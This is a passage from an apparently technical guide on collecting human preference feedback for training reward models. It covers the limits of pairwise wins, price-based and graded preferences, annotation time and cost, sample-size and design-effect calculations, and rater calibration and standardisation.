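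Some patterns of choice don't fit any set of scores. Suppose that 70% of raters prefer a short reply to a detailed one, 70% prefer the detailed reply to a friendly one, and 70% prefer the friendly reply to the short one. Pukdee and colleagues show that training finds the scores whose predictions come closest to the real choices on average, giving more weight to pairs that raters compare more often. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the three replies get the same score and every prediction becomes 50%, as if raters had no preference.

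Wins also don't show how much each one matters. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two models on three messages. Model A avoids a dangerous medical error on one, and model B has slightly better style on the other two. The table gives the paper's figures under developer 1 and adds an invented developer 2, who hardly cares about the medical question.

| Message | Better model | Value of the gain to developer 1 | Value of the gain to developer 2 |
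|---|---|---|---|
| Medical question | A | 100 | 0.1 |
| First style question | B | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Second style question | B | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Developer 1 should choose model A, which is ahead by 99.6 points, and Developer 2 should choose model B, which is ahead by 0.3. But both would record one win for A and two for B. A training method that receives only wins must therefore choose the same model for both developers, which is wrong for one of them. Repeating the comparisons wouldn't help, because it would produce the same wins.

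Whitfill and Slocum's theorem generalises this example. No method that uses only such wins can pick the most preferred model for every possible preference and set of available models. The proof assumes that the developer's preferences are consistent enough for the values of individual replies to be added up. It also assumes that raters compare only replies to the same message and always give the same answer about the same pair. The limitation applies only when choosing between models involves a trade-off, because wins are enough to identify a model that is at least as good as its rivals on every message.

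This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often ordinary training goes wrong. Trade-offs do occur in practice, though. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 test examples through a DPO run and found that 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with, although the average loss fell.

The assumption that raters never vary can be challenged, because the Bradley-Terry model uses their variation to estimate the gap between two replies, with a larger majority implying a larger gap. Whitfill and Slocum answer that the size of the majority measures how obvious a difference is, which may have little to do with its importance. Almost everyone prefers a reply without a glaring spelling mistake to one with it, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so both gaps look equally large. Whitfill and Slocum also note that most datasets compare each pair only once, so there is no frequency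 to measure.

When the same pair of replies hasn't been compared repeatedly, a reward model can learn from many similar pairs instead. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) note in *ResponseRank* that ordinary training has to learn the strength of preferences this way. Learning from similar pairs gives a better estimate of how often people would choose each reply, but it doesn't answer the objection that how often people prefer a reply differs from how important that preference is.

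The theorem seems to have no published rebuttal, but *ResponseRank* suggests a way around it. Raters could rank the improvements themselves, for instance by saying that fixing the medical error is a bigger gain than improving the style of another reply. This feedback is still ordinal, but it compares improvements across different messages. Under reasonable assumptions, enough of these rankings determine the relative sizes of all the improvements.

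Kaufmann and colleagues infer the rankings from response times or agreement between raters, because people tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference. They compare times only within similar groups, such as one rater's answers, since some people are slower than others. In simulations with artificial response times, their method matched ordinary training with 61% to 83% of the data. But response times may have the same weakness as choice frequencies, because a rater can spot a spelling mistake in a second but may need a minute to notice a medical error.

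### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking raters to rank two replies and then enter the most they would pay to get the better one instead of the worse one. Five dollars is worth five times as much as one dollar, at least for small sums, so a developer can add up these amounts across messages. Star ratings don't allow this, since a five-star reply isn't necessarily five times as good as a one-star reply.

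Whitfill and Slocum hired five raters, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, who gave more than 25,000 judgements on pairs from Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena. For some of these judgements, the raters valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1 rather than in money. Whitfill and Slocum divided each rater's figures by that rater's standard deviation so that people who named large sums didn't dominate. The raters estimated that giving a price took 6% to 10% longer than just choosing, but this is anecdotal.

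Training then makes the gap between two scores match the price. If a is the better reply, b the worse one and w the price, each pair adds this to the loss:

(R(a) − R(b) − w)²

Whitfill and Slocum also adapted DPO to use prices. On pairs held out from training, the adapted method predicted prices with 56% less squared error than ordinary DPO trained on which response won. The prices must therefore contain a pattern that a model can learn. But the test compared predictions with prices, which gave the model trained on prices an advantage. The result therefore doesn't show that prices measure quality better.

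They also argue that the spread of prices doesn't match the logistic curve that the Bradley-Terry model implies. This argument is weak because the model's formula describes the randomness in choices between the same two replies and makes no assumption about how large the gaps are across different pairs.

The most direct test of their theory used pairs of models that differed on only three messages. Raters chose and priced the replies, then said which model they preferred overall. Training on prices favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on wins alone. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, prices led to the right model 92% of the time and wins 33%. These figures add up to more than 100% because either choice counted as right when a rater liked both models equally. Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several versions of this test and expanded the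 one with promising results, which may have inflated the difference.

One simulation treated an existing reward model's scores as the true values of replies. Training on the exact gaps between scores produced replies with a 50% higher average score than training only on which reply scored higher. Precise numbers could therefore be useful, but the prices people put on replies are much noisier.

Finally, they trained a model with 7 billion parameters on the human prices and tested it on new pairs. It favoured the raters' preferred reply in 51.6% of pairs, compared with 51.1% after training on wins. When they weighted the pairs by price, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. An AI judge sorted the pairs by kind of improvement. Training on prices did better than training on wins for substantive improvements (47.2% against 44.8%) but worse for style (55.6% against 66.7%).

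The price-trained model also beat GPT-4 more often on Arena-Hard, a test with difficult user requests. Whitfill and Slocum describe this as almost 55% more wins, but the win rates were only 5.9% and 3.8%. They report no significance tests for this experiment. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the two models scored almost the same, at 33.7% and 33.3%. Training on prices seems to have shifted the model's answers from style to substance, as the theory predicts, but there is little sign that it made them more accurate.

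The raters never had to pay the prices they named, so they may have exaggerated them. Whitfill and Slocum cite economics research that found no major difference between stated and real payments. If a rater exaggerates every price by the same factor, dividing by the standard deviation also removes the exaggeration. Uneven exaggeration would do more harm, for example if raters named a large sum for any question about medicine, however small the improvement.

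Five raters are also too few to show how the method would work with a large and varied workforce. Only one person priced each training pair, and on a small separate set the raters agreed about 67% of the time. Dividing by each rater's standard deviation assumes that all five saw equally important pairs, since a rater who happened to get more serious cases should have named larger sums. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that asking people how strong their preferences are takes extra effort, and that people have trouble judging this.

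*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that pooling comparisons from many people doesn't produce a neutral "human preference", because the result depends on who answers and how the training combines their answers. Prices have the same problem. Whitfill and Slocum avoid it by defining the goal as the developer's own preference, but hired raters may not share that preference or know enough to set a sensible price. A rater who misses the error in the loan conversation might pay extra for the reply that states 327.78 euros most confidently.

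### "Slightly better" and "much better"

A graded preference asks raters which reply is better and roughly by how much. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that a plain choice between two replies discards ties and finer answers such as "slightly better". For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues had raters mark one reply as "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other. They left out a tie option so that raters would look closely at small differences, but included "Neither response is valid" for pairs in which both replies were too bad to compare.

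The grades contained useful information. Slight preferences most often corresponded to a one-point gap in helpfulness scores, and 93% of strong preferences to a gap of three or four points. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* also gives a theoretical reason to collect grades. If the graded answers are unbiased, finer grades reduce a model's Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily the model can fit random noise.

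Grades such as "much better" and "slightly better" only partly capture how important a difference is. Suppose they count as 3 points and 1 point. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, model A would win by 3 to 2, which is the correct result for their developer. But if model B had four small style gains instead of two, it would win by 4 to 3, even though the true values would be 100 for A and 0.8 for B. Raters may also choose "much better" because a difference is obvious rather than important. Clear instructions can help, for example by reserving the top grade for differences that would change what a user does.

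Grades also depend partly on each rater's private scale, because raters differ on what "slightly" means. This matters less than with stars, because a rater who says "much better" too freely still picks the same winner. The "neither" option also restores some absolute information. Wang and colleagues left those answers out of their training data, but a developer could use them to find messages that the model can't handle.

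Raters can also score two replies side by side, as participants did for PRISM. The scores show which reply the rater prefers and by how much, and give some idea of how good each one is. But developers should be careful about combining these scores with ratings of single replies, because side-by-side and single-reply judgments often disagreed in Bansal and colleagues' test.

### Choosing between them

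Comparisons are better when the model can produce two replies to the same message and the aim is to improve on what it already does. They are especially useful when the replies are close in quality, or when many raters with different standards work over several months. They also suit matters of taste. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, part of an online course on training from feedback, describes developers using preferences when a question has no right answer, such as which of two poems is better.

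Ratings make more sense when only one reply exists or when the developer needs to know whether a reply is good enough to use. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) similarly recommends that reward models score replies separately when each needs its own score, and compare them in pairs when only relative quality matters. For a question with a checkable answer, like the loan payment, raters should also say whether the answer is correct, because neither a star rating nor a comparison records this directly.

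If some mistakes are far more serious than others, a plain choice loses too much information. Grades are an easy improvement, and most raters will understand them immediately. Prices could capture much larger differences in importance, but the evidence for them comes from only five raters and involved no real payments, so a developer should try them on a small set first. In that trial, several people should independently price some of the same pairs. Raters should also say which of two complete models they prefer, so that the developer can check whether the prices favor the same model.

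## Estimating how many judgements are needed and what they cost

The cost of collecting feedback is the number of judgements multiplied by the time each one takes and the raters' hourly pay. Raters spend most of that time reading and checking. They can click a star or the better reply in a second, but may need minutes to read a conversation and work out whether the answer is right. The length and difficulty of the conversation therefore tend to affect the cost more than how raters record their judgement.

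### Reading takes most of the time

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), four people judged pairs of long replies to deliberately hard questions about a document, such as a news article or a research paper. Choosing the better reply took 419 seconds on average. The full task, in which raters also highlighted the passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons for each, took 455 seconds, only 9% longer. Whitfill and Slocum's raters guessed at a similar increase in time for naming a price.

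The highlighting must have taken more than the extra 36 seconds, because an average pair received about ten highlights and 40 ticked reasons. Raters probably marked passages as they read and then had less to work out when they chose. CH-Wang and colleagues similarly argue that a careful choice already requires raters to read everything and think through their reasons, so recording those reasons adds little.

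Shorter replies take far less time. In *PersonaJudge* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 32 professional raters made 4,200 judgements on conversations of three to five turns from Anthropic's helpful-harmless data. They read the conversation and two candidate replies, then chose one reply or "neutral". Each judgement took about 57 seconds on average, roughly a seventh of the time CH-Wang and colleagues' raters needed. This average excludes pauses of more than 30 seconds. Some of those may have been silent reading, and an employer would normally pay for all of them, so a budget should allow for more than 57 seconds per judgement.

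He and colleagues also asked the raters to watch a replay of their work and explain their reasoning aloud. This added 275 to 309 seconds per item, about five times as long as the judgement took. Collecting reasons therefore takes little time if raters tick them during the first reading, but much more if they have to go back and explain them.

A comparison gives the rater twice as much to read as a single rating, so it may not be faster, despite its reputation for being quick. Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, timed eight people as they judged how well captions described images. Rating one caption took 10.16 seconds, and choosing between two captions for the same image took 9.52. Four people were faster at rating and four at comparing. Minni and colleagues count this as support for comparisons being faster, although the difference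 was not significant. They also cite a study of paintings in which a rating took 27 seconds and a comparison took 10, and suggest that comparisons save more time when the decision is harder. Comparing paintings may also save more time because people can take in a second painting at a glance, while a second text takes time to read.

Comparing two whole conversations can take longer than scoring one, because the extra reading can take more time than the easier decision saves. This was the case for readers in Finch and colleagues' study.

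Detailed marking can also add much more than 9%. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), professional translators judged short passages in three ways: marking every error in a single translation, marking every error in two translations side by side, or just choosing the better of two. Song and colleagues estimate that choosing costs about a third less than marking errors in single translations. The passages averaged only 32 words for Chinese to English and 72 for English to German, so there was little to read, and the translators had to give every error a category and a severity. In CH-Wang and colleagues' task, reading took much longer and raters could mark as few passages as they liked.

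Simply choosing the better of two translations was cheaper and good enough for ranking translation systems. All three methods put the systems in the same order in nine of ten pairs, and in the tenth the simple choice showed no significant difference. But translators called 16% to 19% of passages equal when they only had to choose, while error marking on single translations gave equal scores for about 7%. Translators agreed most when marking errors side by side, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25 for Chinese to English and 0.36 for English to German. The simple choice reached 0.24 for both, hardly more than the 0.22 and 0.23 for marking single translations. Song and colleagues collected the single-translation marks a year before the rest, so some of these differences could come from the translators' extra experience.

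### Lawyers comparing and scoring the same kind of work

Fast judgements are only useful if they are accurate. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured speed and accuracy on 30 realistic legal tasks, such as revising a contract clause or preparing questions for a client interview. They had the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 write excellent, good and intermediate answers by telling it how much depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgement and nuance to show.

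The raters were 51 practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. Each lawyer alternated between two methods from task to task. In the first, the lawyer scored one answer from each level against a rubric that legal experts had written for that task. In the second, the lawyer saw the three possible pairs of answers and picked the better answer in each. The lawyers gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences in all.

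| | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| **Single judgements that favoured the higher level** | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| **Mean rank correlation with the intended order** | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| **Median time per judgement** | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

Comparisons were more accurate on both measures and took less than half the time. A rank correlation of 1 means the lawyers' combined judgements put the three levels in the intended order, and −1 means they reversed it. The gap between the rank correlations (0.908 and 0.150) looks much larger than the gap between the percentages (66.9% and 54.2%) because pooling judgements removes a lot of noise. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each lawyer is right 66.9% of the time and they judge independently, the majority is right about 93% of the time. The percentages are the better guide for a developer who can afford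 only one judgement per pair.

Length probably explains much of this result. The higher-quality answer was also longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, so a lawyer who always chose the longer answer would have almost always matched the intended order. Yang and colleagues therefore brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 more comparisons, keeping each excellent answer but replacing the weaker one with a new version that was longer than the excellent answer. The excellent answers won 43.7% of these comparisons, down from 70.3% of the original ones.

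To estimate the role of length, Yang and colleagues assumed that being longer had helped the excellent answer as much as being shorter now hurt it. If L is the effect of length and Q is the effect of everything else, then

0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L

0.437 = 0.5 + Q − L

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0 percentage points, so length accounts for about 66% of the original advantage over chance. Under this model, excellent answers would win 57% of comparisons between answers of equal length. That is close to the 54.2% for rubrics. However, length may have helped the rubric scores too, and Yang and colleagues didn't repeat that part of the experiment with longer weak answers.

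The estimate doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased. A longer legal answer may cover more risks and exceptions, and the new versions may have been better as well as longer. The remaining 34% is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% to 57%.

The lawyers' speed is another reason for caution. Excellent answers were typically twice as long as intermediate ones, and in half of all pairs the lengths differed by at least 595 words, so the three answers to a typical task probably came to at least 2,600 words. A lawyer who took the median time for each of the three comparisons spent under six minutes on them, and would have had to read more than 450 words a minute, about twice the normal speed, to get through all three answers. Some lawyers must have skimmed, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they may have saved time with shortcuts such as favouring the longer answer.

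The intended order is also an imperfect standard. All six qualities rose and fell together, whereas a real answer might be thorough but imprecise. Experts wrote the rubrics before Yang and colleagues decided how to vary the answers, so the rubrics may have covered points that the variation hardly affected. About three-quarters of the comparisons between answers from different levels on single criteria were ties.

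Checking an answer against a long list of criteria is slower than giving it an overall score and may direct a lawyer's attention to different things, so an advantage for comparisons over rubric scores doesn't show that comparisons beat star ratings. Rubric scores also show why an answer fell short, which may be worth the extra three minutes if the developer needs to fix a particular fault.

### What 100 hours buys

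The measured times give very different numbers of judgements for the same 100 hours.

| Task | Time per judgement | Judgements in 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Rating one image caption (Minni and colleagues) | 10.16 seconds | 35,400 |
| Comparing two captions for one image (Minni and colleagues) | 9.52 seconds | 37,800 |
| Comparing two replies in a short conversation (He and colleagues) | 57 seconds | 6,300 |
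| Comparing two legal answers (Yang and colleagues) | 1.92 minutes | 3,125 |
| Scoring a legal answer with a rubric (Yang and colleagues) | 4.73 minutes | 1,268 |
| Comparing two long replies (CH-Wang and colleagues) | 419 seconds | 859 |
| Comparing them and marking passages (CH-Wang and colleagues) | 455 seconds | 791 |

The legal figures are too optimistic because they use medians, which barely change when a few slow judgements add a lot to the total time. Yang and colleagues' lawyers spent 242 hours on the whole project, or about 4.8 minutes per judgement across both methods, excluding the 56 judgements that took over half an hour. At that rate, 100 hours would yield about 1,240 judgements, split evenly between the two methods. A developer should therefore run a short trial on its own material and use the mean time per judgement to estimate the total.

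Pay can affect the cost even more. Yang and colleagues valued the time of lawyers from large firms at $1,000 an hour and of those hired through a data company at $125. The total came to $48,500, about $16 per judgement, although many of the lawyers worked for free. A comparison that takes 419 seconds costs about $15 at the lower rate and $116 at the higher one.

Having raters mark passages seems to get around these limits by producing more training pairs per judgement. In CH-Wang and colleagues' study, raters marked passages in each reply, and the model that wrote the reply then revised the disliked ones one at a time. Each revision gave a training pair in which the new version was preferred to the previous one. A pair of replies had 9.4 disliked passages on average, so together with the rater's choice between the replies, it could supply 10.4 training pairs instead of one. At that rate,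 791 marked pairs would give about 8,200 training pairs, nearly ten times as many as 859 plain choices.

But these 8,200 pairs carry less information than 8,200 separate judgements, because all the pairs from one item depend on the same rater's reading of the same two replies. If the rater misses the wrong payment of 327.78 euros in the loan conversation but dislikes the tone of five sentences, the model produces five pairs that train it to improve its tone, and every version may still contain the wrong payment. Raters also don't check that each revision is an improvement, and CH-Wang and colleagues warn that the partly revised versions may be inconsistent in style.

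CH-Wang and colleagues' training results support this. Human judges compared the trained models, and their choices were converted into Elo scores. The model trained on plain choices scored 1465. Training on one pair per marked reply, with the original as the loser and the fully revised version as the winner, raised the score to 1612. Using all 1,303 single-step revisions raised it to 1634, but the 22-point difference was not statistically significant, and on the usual Elo scale it means winning about 53% of comparisons. Training on only 277 of the single-step pairs still gave a score of 1620, so having nearly five times as many added very little. The marks helped a great deal, mainly because they produced better pairs.

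A similar limit appeared when Minni and colleagues trained a model to judge captions. They generated comparisons from a fixed set of 12,485 rated captions, and the caption with the higher average rating won each comparison. The model did best with about 7,500 comparisons, and generating up to 62,000 from the same ratings didn't improve it. No simple formula gives the number of judgements needed for training, so developers have to train on increasing numbers of them and see where the improvement stops. New conversations are more likely to help than more pairs from the same ones.

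### How many comparisons reveal a difference

When the aim is to test whether one model is better than another, a developer can calculate the number of judgements in advance. Suppose raters would prefer the new model 55% of the time. The developer wants only a 5% chance of announcing a difference if the models are really equal, and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The second figure is the power of the test. The number of independent comparisons needed is

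n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / (0.55 − 0.5)² ≈ 780

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit, counting errors in both directions, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% power. The square roots measure how much individual choices vary when the true win rate is 50% or 55%. The denominator is the squared margin, so halving the margin requires about four times as many judgements.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed | Hours at 57 seconds each | Hours at 419 seconds each |
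|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | under 1 | 5 |
| 60% | 194 | 3 | 23 |
| 55% | 780 | 12 | 91 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 78 | 570 |

With long replies, 100 hours of rating yields 859 plain choices, just enough to detect a 55% win rate. Reflection's raters preferred Beam to a rival in 56.3% of comparisons, and confirming an advantage of that size would take about 490 comparisons. The 93% win rate in Smith and colleagues' study of older chatbots was much easier to establish, which is partly why about six worker-hours per question could be enough.

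*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) found that most comparisons between models in large collections of human preferences, covering chat, images and code, had small margins and needed far more judgements than researchers usually collect. An inconclusive result therefore often means that the test was too small. If the true win rate is 52%, a test with 780 comparisons will miss the difference about 80% of the time, and the developer may wrongly conclude that the models are equal.

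Choosing messages carefully doesn't always help. Lee shows that when all types of message are about equally informative, no way of dividing the judgements between them does much better than sampling each type in proportion. Margins were larger on carefully selected test sets, and variation between messages was lower by a factor of 1.5. But such a set only shows a developer how the models compare on those messages, which may differ from what users ask.

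Ties also increase the number of judgements needed. In a study by He and colleagues, raters chose "neutral" for 31% of the helpfulness comparisons. At that rate, a developer who excludes neutral answers would need about 1,130 judgements to get 780 with a winner.

Testing several models at once also leaves fewer judgements for each pair of models. CH-Wang and colleagues compared seven models using 263 human judgements, an average of fewer than 13 per pair. Elo scores combine evidence across all the pairs, but the margins of error were still wide. The model trained on plain choices was between 4 and 247 Elo points behind the best one.

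### Six turns are not six independent judgements

The calculation assumes that each choice is independent of the others, which isn't true when a rater judges several turns of the same conversation. A rater who likes one model's style will probably prefer it at several turns. The topic may also suit one model better, and an early mistake can affect every later turn.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which shows how many times more judgements a study needs because they come in groups:

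design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Correlation between judgements from the same conversation multiplies the number of judgements needed by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgements per conversation and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. ρ is 0 if the judgements are unrelated and 1 if the model that wins one turn of a conversation always wins the others too. With six turns and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2. Detecting a 55% win rate then takes about 1,560 turn judgements (260 conversations) instead of 780.

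| Correlation within a conversation | Design effect | Turn judgements needed | Conversations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 780 | 130 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 1,560 | 260 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 2,730 | 455 |
| 1 | 6 | 4,680 | 780 |

The correlation of 0.2 is only an assumption for this example, so a developer should estimate the real value from a trial. For each six-turn conversation, the developer records the share of turns the new model won, then calculates the variance of those shares. If the turns were independent and the models about equal, the variance would be 0.25 / 6, or about 0.042. A variance of 0.083 would mean a design effect of 2. An estimate from 30 conversations is typically off by about a quarter in either direction, so it is safer to plan for a somewhat higher figure.

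Longer conversations quickly stop adding information about the overall win rate. At a correlation of 0.2, six turns are worth three independent judgements and twenty turns are worth just over four. No number of turns would be worth more than five. However, an extra turn can be cheaper than a new conversation, because the rater already knows the history. The most efficient number of turns is

m = √((s / t) × (1 − ρ) / ρ)

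where s is the time needed to start a new conversation and t is the time each turn takes. If starting takes four times as long as judging a turn and the correlation is 0.2, the best length is four turns. This applies only when the developer wants an overall win rate. Finding out whether a model contradicts itself at turn 15 still takes conversations with at least 15 turns.

The same correction applies to raters. Suppose ten people make 78 comparisons each and the correlation between two choices by the same person is only 0.02. The design effect is 1 + 77 × 0.02 = 2.54, so the 780 comparisons are worth about 307 independent ones. If 78 people make ten comparisons each, the design effect falls to 1.18 and the 780 comparisons are worth about 660. Hiring more people costs more in training and supervision, but individual tastes don't average out in a small team.

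## Measuring rater noise and calibrating raters

A reply may get two stars because it is bad or because the rater is strict, and a single score can't show which. To find out, a developer has to ask raters to judge some items twice and ask different raters to judge some of the same items. Calibration starts with the instructions raters get before they rate anything.

### Instructions and a qualifying round

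Raters need written anchors, which describe what each score means and give an example reply for it. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018), students rated translations on a five-point scale with only a brief label for each score, from "very bad" to "very good". *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reprints much fuller instructions, which OpenAI gave to people rating news summaries from 1 to 7. On the accuracy scale, a summary with no incorrect or misleading statements gets 7, and one that adds or contradicts even a small detail gets at most 5.

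Raters agreed more on accuracy (a weighted kappa of 0.50) than on coherence (0.31), where the anchors use looser phrases such as "a bit hard to understand". Concrete anchors may have helped, but accuracy may also be easier to judge. For the loan conversation, an accuracy anchor could specify one star for any reply with the wrong main figure, however well it reads, with the 327.78-euro reply as the example.

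In a qualifying round, candidates rate perhaps 20 items that experts have already scored and explained. The experts should be able to justify each score from the instructions, because otherwise the round selects people who share the experts' taste. The developer discusses mistakes with each candidate and gives more training to those who still make them.

Companies that score school tests train and calibrate large pools of raters, many of whom do the work for years. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish cite research that found few large rater effects in such pools. AI developers more often hire crowdworkers or experts for temporary projects, where a few unusual raters can shift the results. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* recommends controls before, during and after scoring, because agreement statistics can't show how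 much error the scores contain or what type it is.

### Hidden repeats

Once rating begins, the developer shows each rater some items a second time without telling them. This measures intra-rater consistency, meaning how closely a rater's second judgement matches the first. Kreutzer and colleagues repeated a quarter of their items and put the two copies in different sections of the task, so that raters were less likely to remember their first answer.

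People often change their choice when they compare the same two chatbot replies again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people judged 75 pairs of replies to their own questions again three days later. They preferred the same reply 68% of the time. The figure was 73.9% where they had first said "much better" and 58.6% where they had said "slightly better", although 75 pairs are too few to be sure of that gap.

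A simple calculation shows how much noise this implies. Suppose each person has a settled preference on every pair and reports it with probability p. The two answers match if both are right or both are wrong, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.68, which gives p = 0.8

Under this assumption, one answer in five goes against the rater's usual preference. A reward model that predicted those preferences perfectly would still match only 80% of the recorded choices.

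Repeats can also identify careless raters. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe a rater who judges a share η of the pairs carefully and answers the rest at random:

P(same answer twice) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

Here δ measures how much even careful judgements vary. If δ is 0.1, a fully careful rater makes the same choice again on 95% of repeated pairs, and a rater who is careful on 80% of pairs does so on 86%. Detecting that difference would take about 64 repeated pairs, with the same error limits as in the earlier sample-size calculation.

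The usual alternative is to have an expert judge some of the same pairs. Liu and colleagues calculate that on three of four preference datasets, even an ideal expert check would need 100 to 500 judgements per rater, because careful people often disagree about close pairs. If an expert has to check several hundred judgements a week from each rater, using raters saves the expert little work. On the fourth dataset, where most pairs had a clear winner, far fewer checks were enough.

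However, the case for repeating pairs depends on δ being small. If the ten people in the three-day test were fully careful and still repeated only 68% of their choices, δ is 0.64. A rater who was careful on 80% of such pairs would repeat 64% of choices, and the developer would need about 1,340 repeats to detect the difference. It is therefore better to repeat pairs with a clear winner.

Repeats also miss any rater who is careless in a consistent way. Someone who always picks the longer reply, or who never checks the loan calculation, will give the same answer every time.

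Inconsistency is also too common for a developer to remove by dismissing a few raters. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined scores from the PRISM and PluriHarms datasets for signs that people answered similar prompts differently, and concluded that inconsistency is routine for the typical rater.

### Shared items and drift

Repeated items show how consistent each rater is, but the developer needs items that everyone scores to compare raters with each other. In the 2022 round of WMT, an annual machine translation competition, several raters scored the same calibration set from 0 to 100. *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* uses those scores to study how differently people use the scale, and shows that small features of the rating screen can also influence raters.

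If it is too expensive to have every rater score the same items, the developer can use groups of raters whose items overlap. If raters A and C have no items in common but both share items with rater B, the developer can still estimate the difference between A and C. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five raters per item and warn against groups of raters whose items nobody outside the group scores.

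The developer can also use shared items to watch for drift, a gradual change in how a rater scores. Suppose a rater scores the same 20 shared conversations in the first and sixth weeks, and the average falls from 3.8 stars to 3.3. If the rater's scores for the same conversation typically change by 0.8 stars between occasions, the average of 20 changes has a standard error of 0.8 / √20, or about 0.18. The drop of half a star is nearly three times that, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the developer should go through recent scores with the rater.

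Raters may start to recognise items they see too often, so later checks should include new conversations that experts have scored to the same standard. The order of items can also affect ratings, because a mediocre reply can look good after three terrible ones. Shuffling the items separately for each rater spreads this effect across the items.

### Standardising each rater's scores

Statistical correction comes last. The simplest kind, standardisation, replaces each score with its distance from the rater's own average, measured in that rater's standard deviations:

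z = (score − rater's mean) / rater's standard deviation

Suppose one rater gives four replies 4, 5, 5 and 4 stars, and another gives 2, 3, 3 and 2. The means are 4.5 and 2.5, and both standard deviations are 0.5. Subtracting each rater's mean from their scores and dividing by their standard deviation turns both sets into −1, 1, 1 and −1. For example, the first rater's 4 becomes (4 − 4.5) / 0.5 = −1. If the raters judged the same four replies, they agreed about which were better, and the two-star gap was only a difference in strictness.

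If the two raters judged different replies, the second set may really have been worse, and standardising would erase a true difference of up to two stars. The developer can estimate how much to correct by having both raters score some of the same conversations. If the first rater averages 4.0 on ten shared conversations and the second averages 3.5, the second is about half a star stricter, so the developer should add half a star to that rater's scores. The remaining gap of 1.5 stars probably reflects a real difference between the replies.

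Standardising can also exaggerate small differences. A rater who saw only good replies and gave them 5, 5, 5 and 4 has a standard deviation of just 0.43, so the four-star reply gets a z of −1.73 and looks like a failure. If a rater gives everything five stars, the standard deviation is zero and the z-score is undefined. Each standardised score depends on what else the rater happened to see, and rankings of whole systems have a related problem. Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, ran simulations based on real competition data and found that unusually good or bad systems could change the rankings.

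Standardising each rater's scores removes differences in how people use a scale, but not their mistakes. In the loan conversation, the rater who missed the error gave the reply with the wrong payment five stars, and the rater who did the calculation gave it one. Standardising each rater's four scores turns these into 0.90 and −1.18. Their average is −0.14, which makes the incorrect reply look ordinary.

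### A test with 800 translations

Kreutzer and colleagues used hidden repeats and standardisation to test whether star ratings or pairwise comparisons gave more reliable feedback. An earlier attempt to train a translation system on shoppers' star ratings had failed, and they suspected that the ratings were unreliable.

Researchers translated sentences from TED talks from German into English with two systems, one of them adapted to such talks. They chose 400 pairs of translations that were similar in length but differed in quality. Sixteen university students rated the 800 translations one at a time from 1 to 5. Fourteen others saw the 400 pairs and chose the better translation or "no preference". All were fluent in both languages, and none saw a professional translation for comparison. Some items were repeated without telling the raters, which brought the rating task to 1,000 items and the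 pair task to 500.

| Krippendorff's alpha | Stars | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| **Between raters, raw** | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| **Between raters, standardised** | 0.28 | not applicable |
| **Between raters, without the most disputed items** | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| **Between raters, without inconsistent raters** | 0.51 (8 raters left) | 0.39 (5 raters left) |
| **Raters with themselves, average** | 0.40 | 0.51 |
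| **Remaining raters with themselves, average** | 0.55 | 0.73 |

Raw agreement was almost equal for star ratings and pairwise comparisons. Standardising the star ratings raised their agreement significantly, which suggests that some students had simply used different parts of the scale. Students who compared pairs repeated their own judgements more reliably than those who gave stars (0.51 against 0.40), but the difference was not statistically significant.

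Filtering produced the largest gains, but whether star ratings or pairwise preferences did better depended on the filter. Star ratings did better after the researchers dropped inconsistent raters, while pairwise preferences did slightly better after they dropped the items with the most varied answers, keeping at least 70% of items. The self-consistency cut-off for raters also differed, at 0.49 for star ratings and 0.66 for pairwise preferences. The figures of 0.51 and 0.39 therefore describe small groups selected by different standards.

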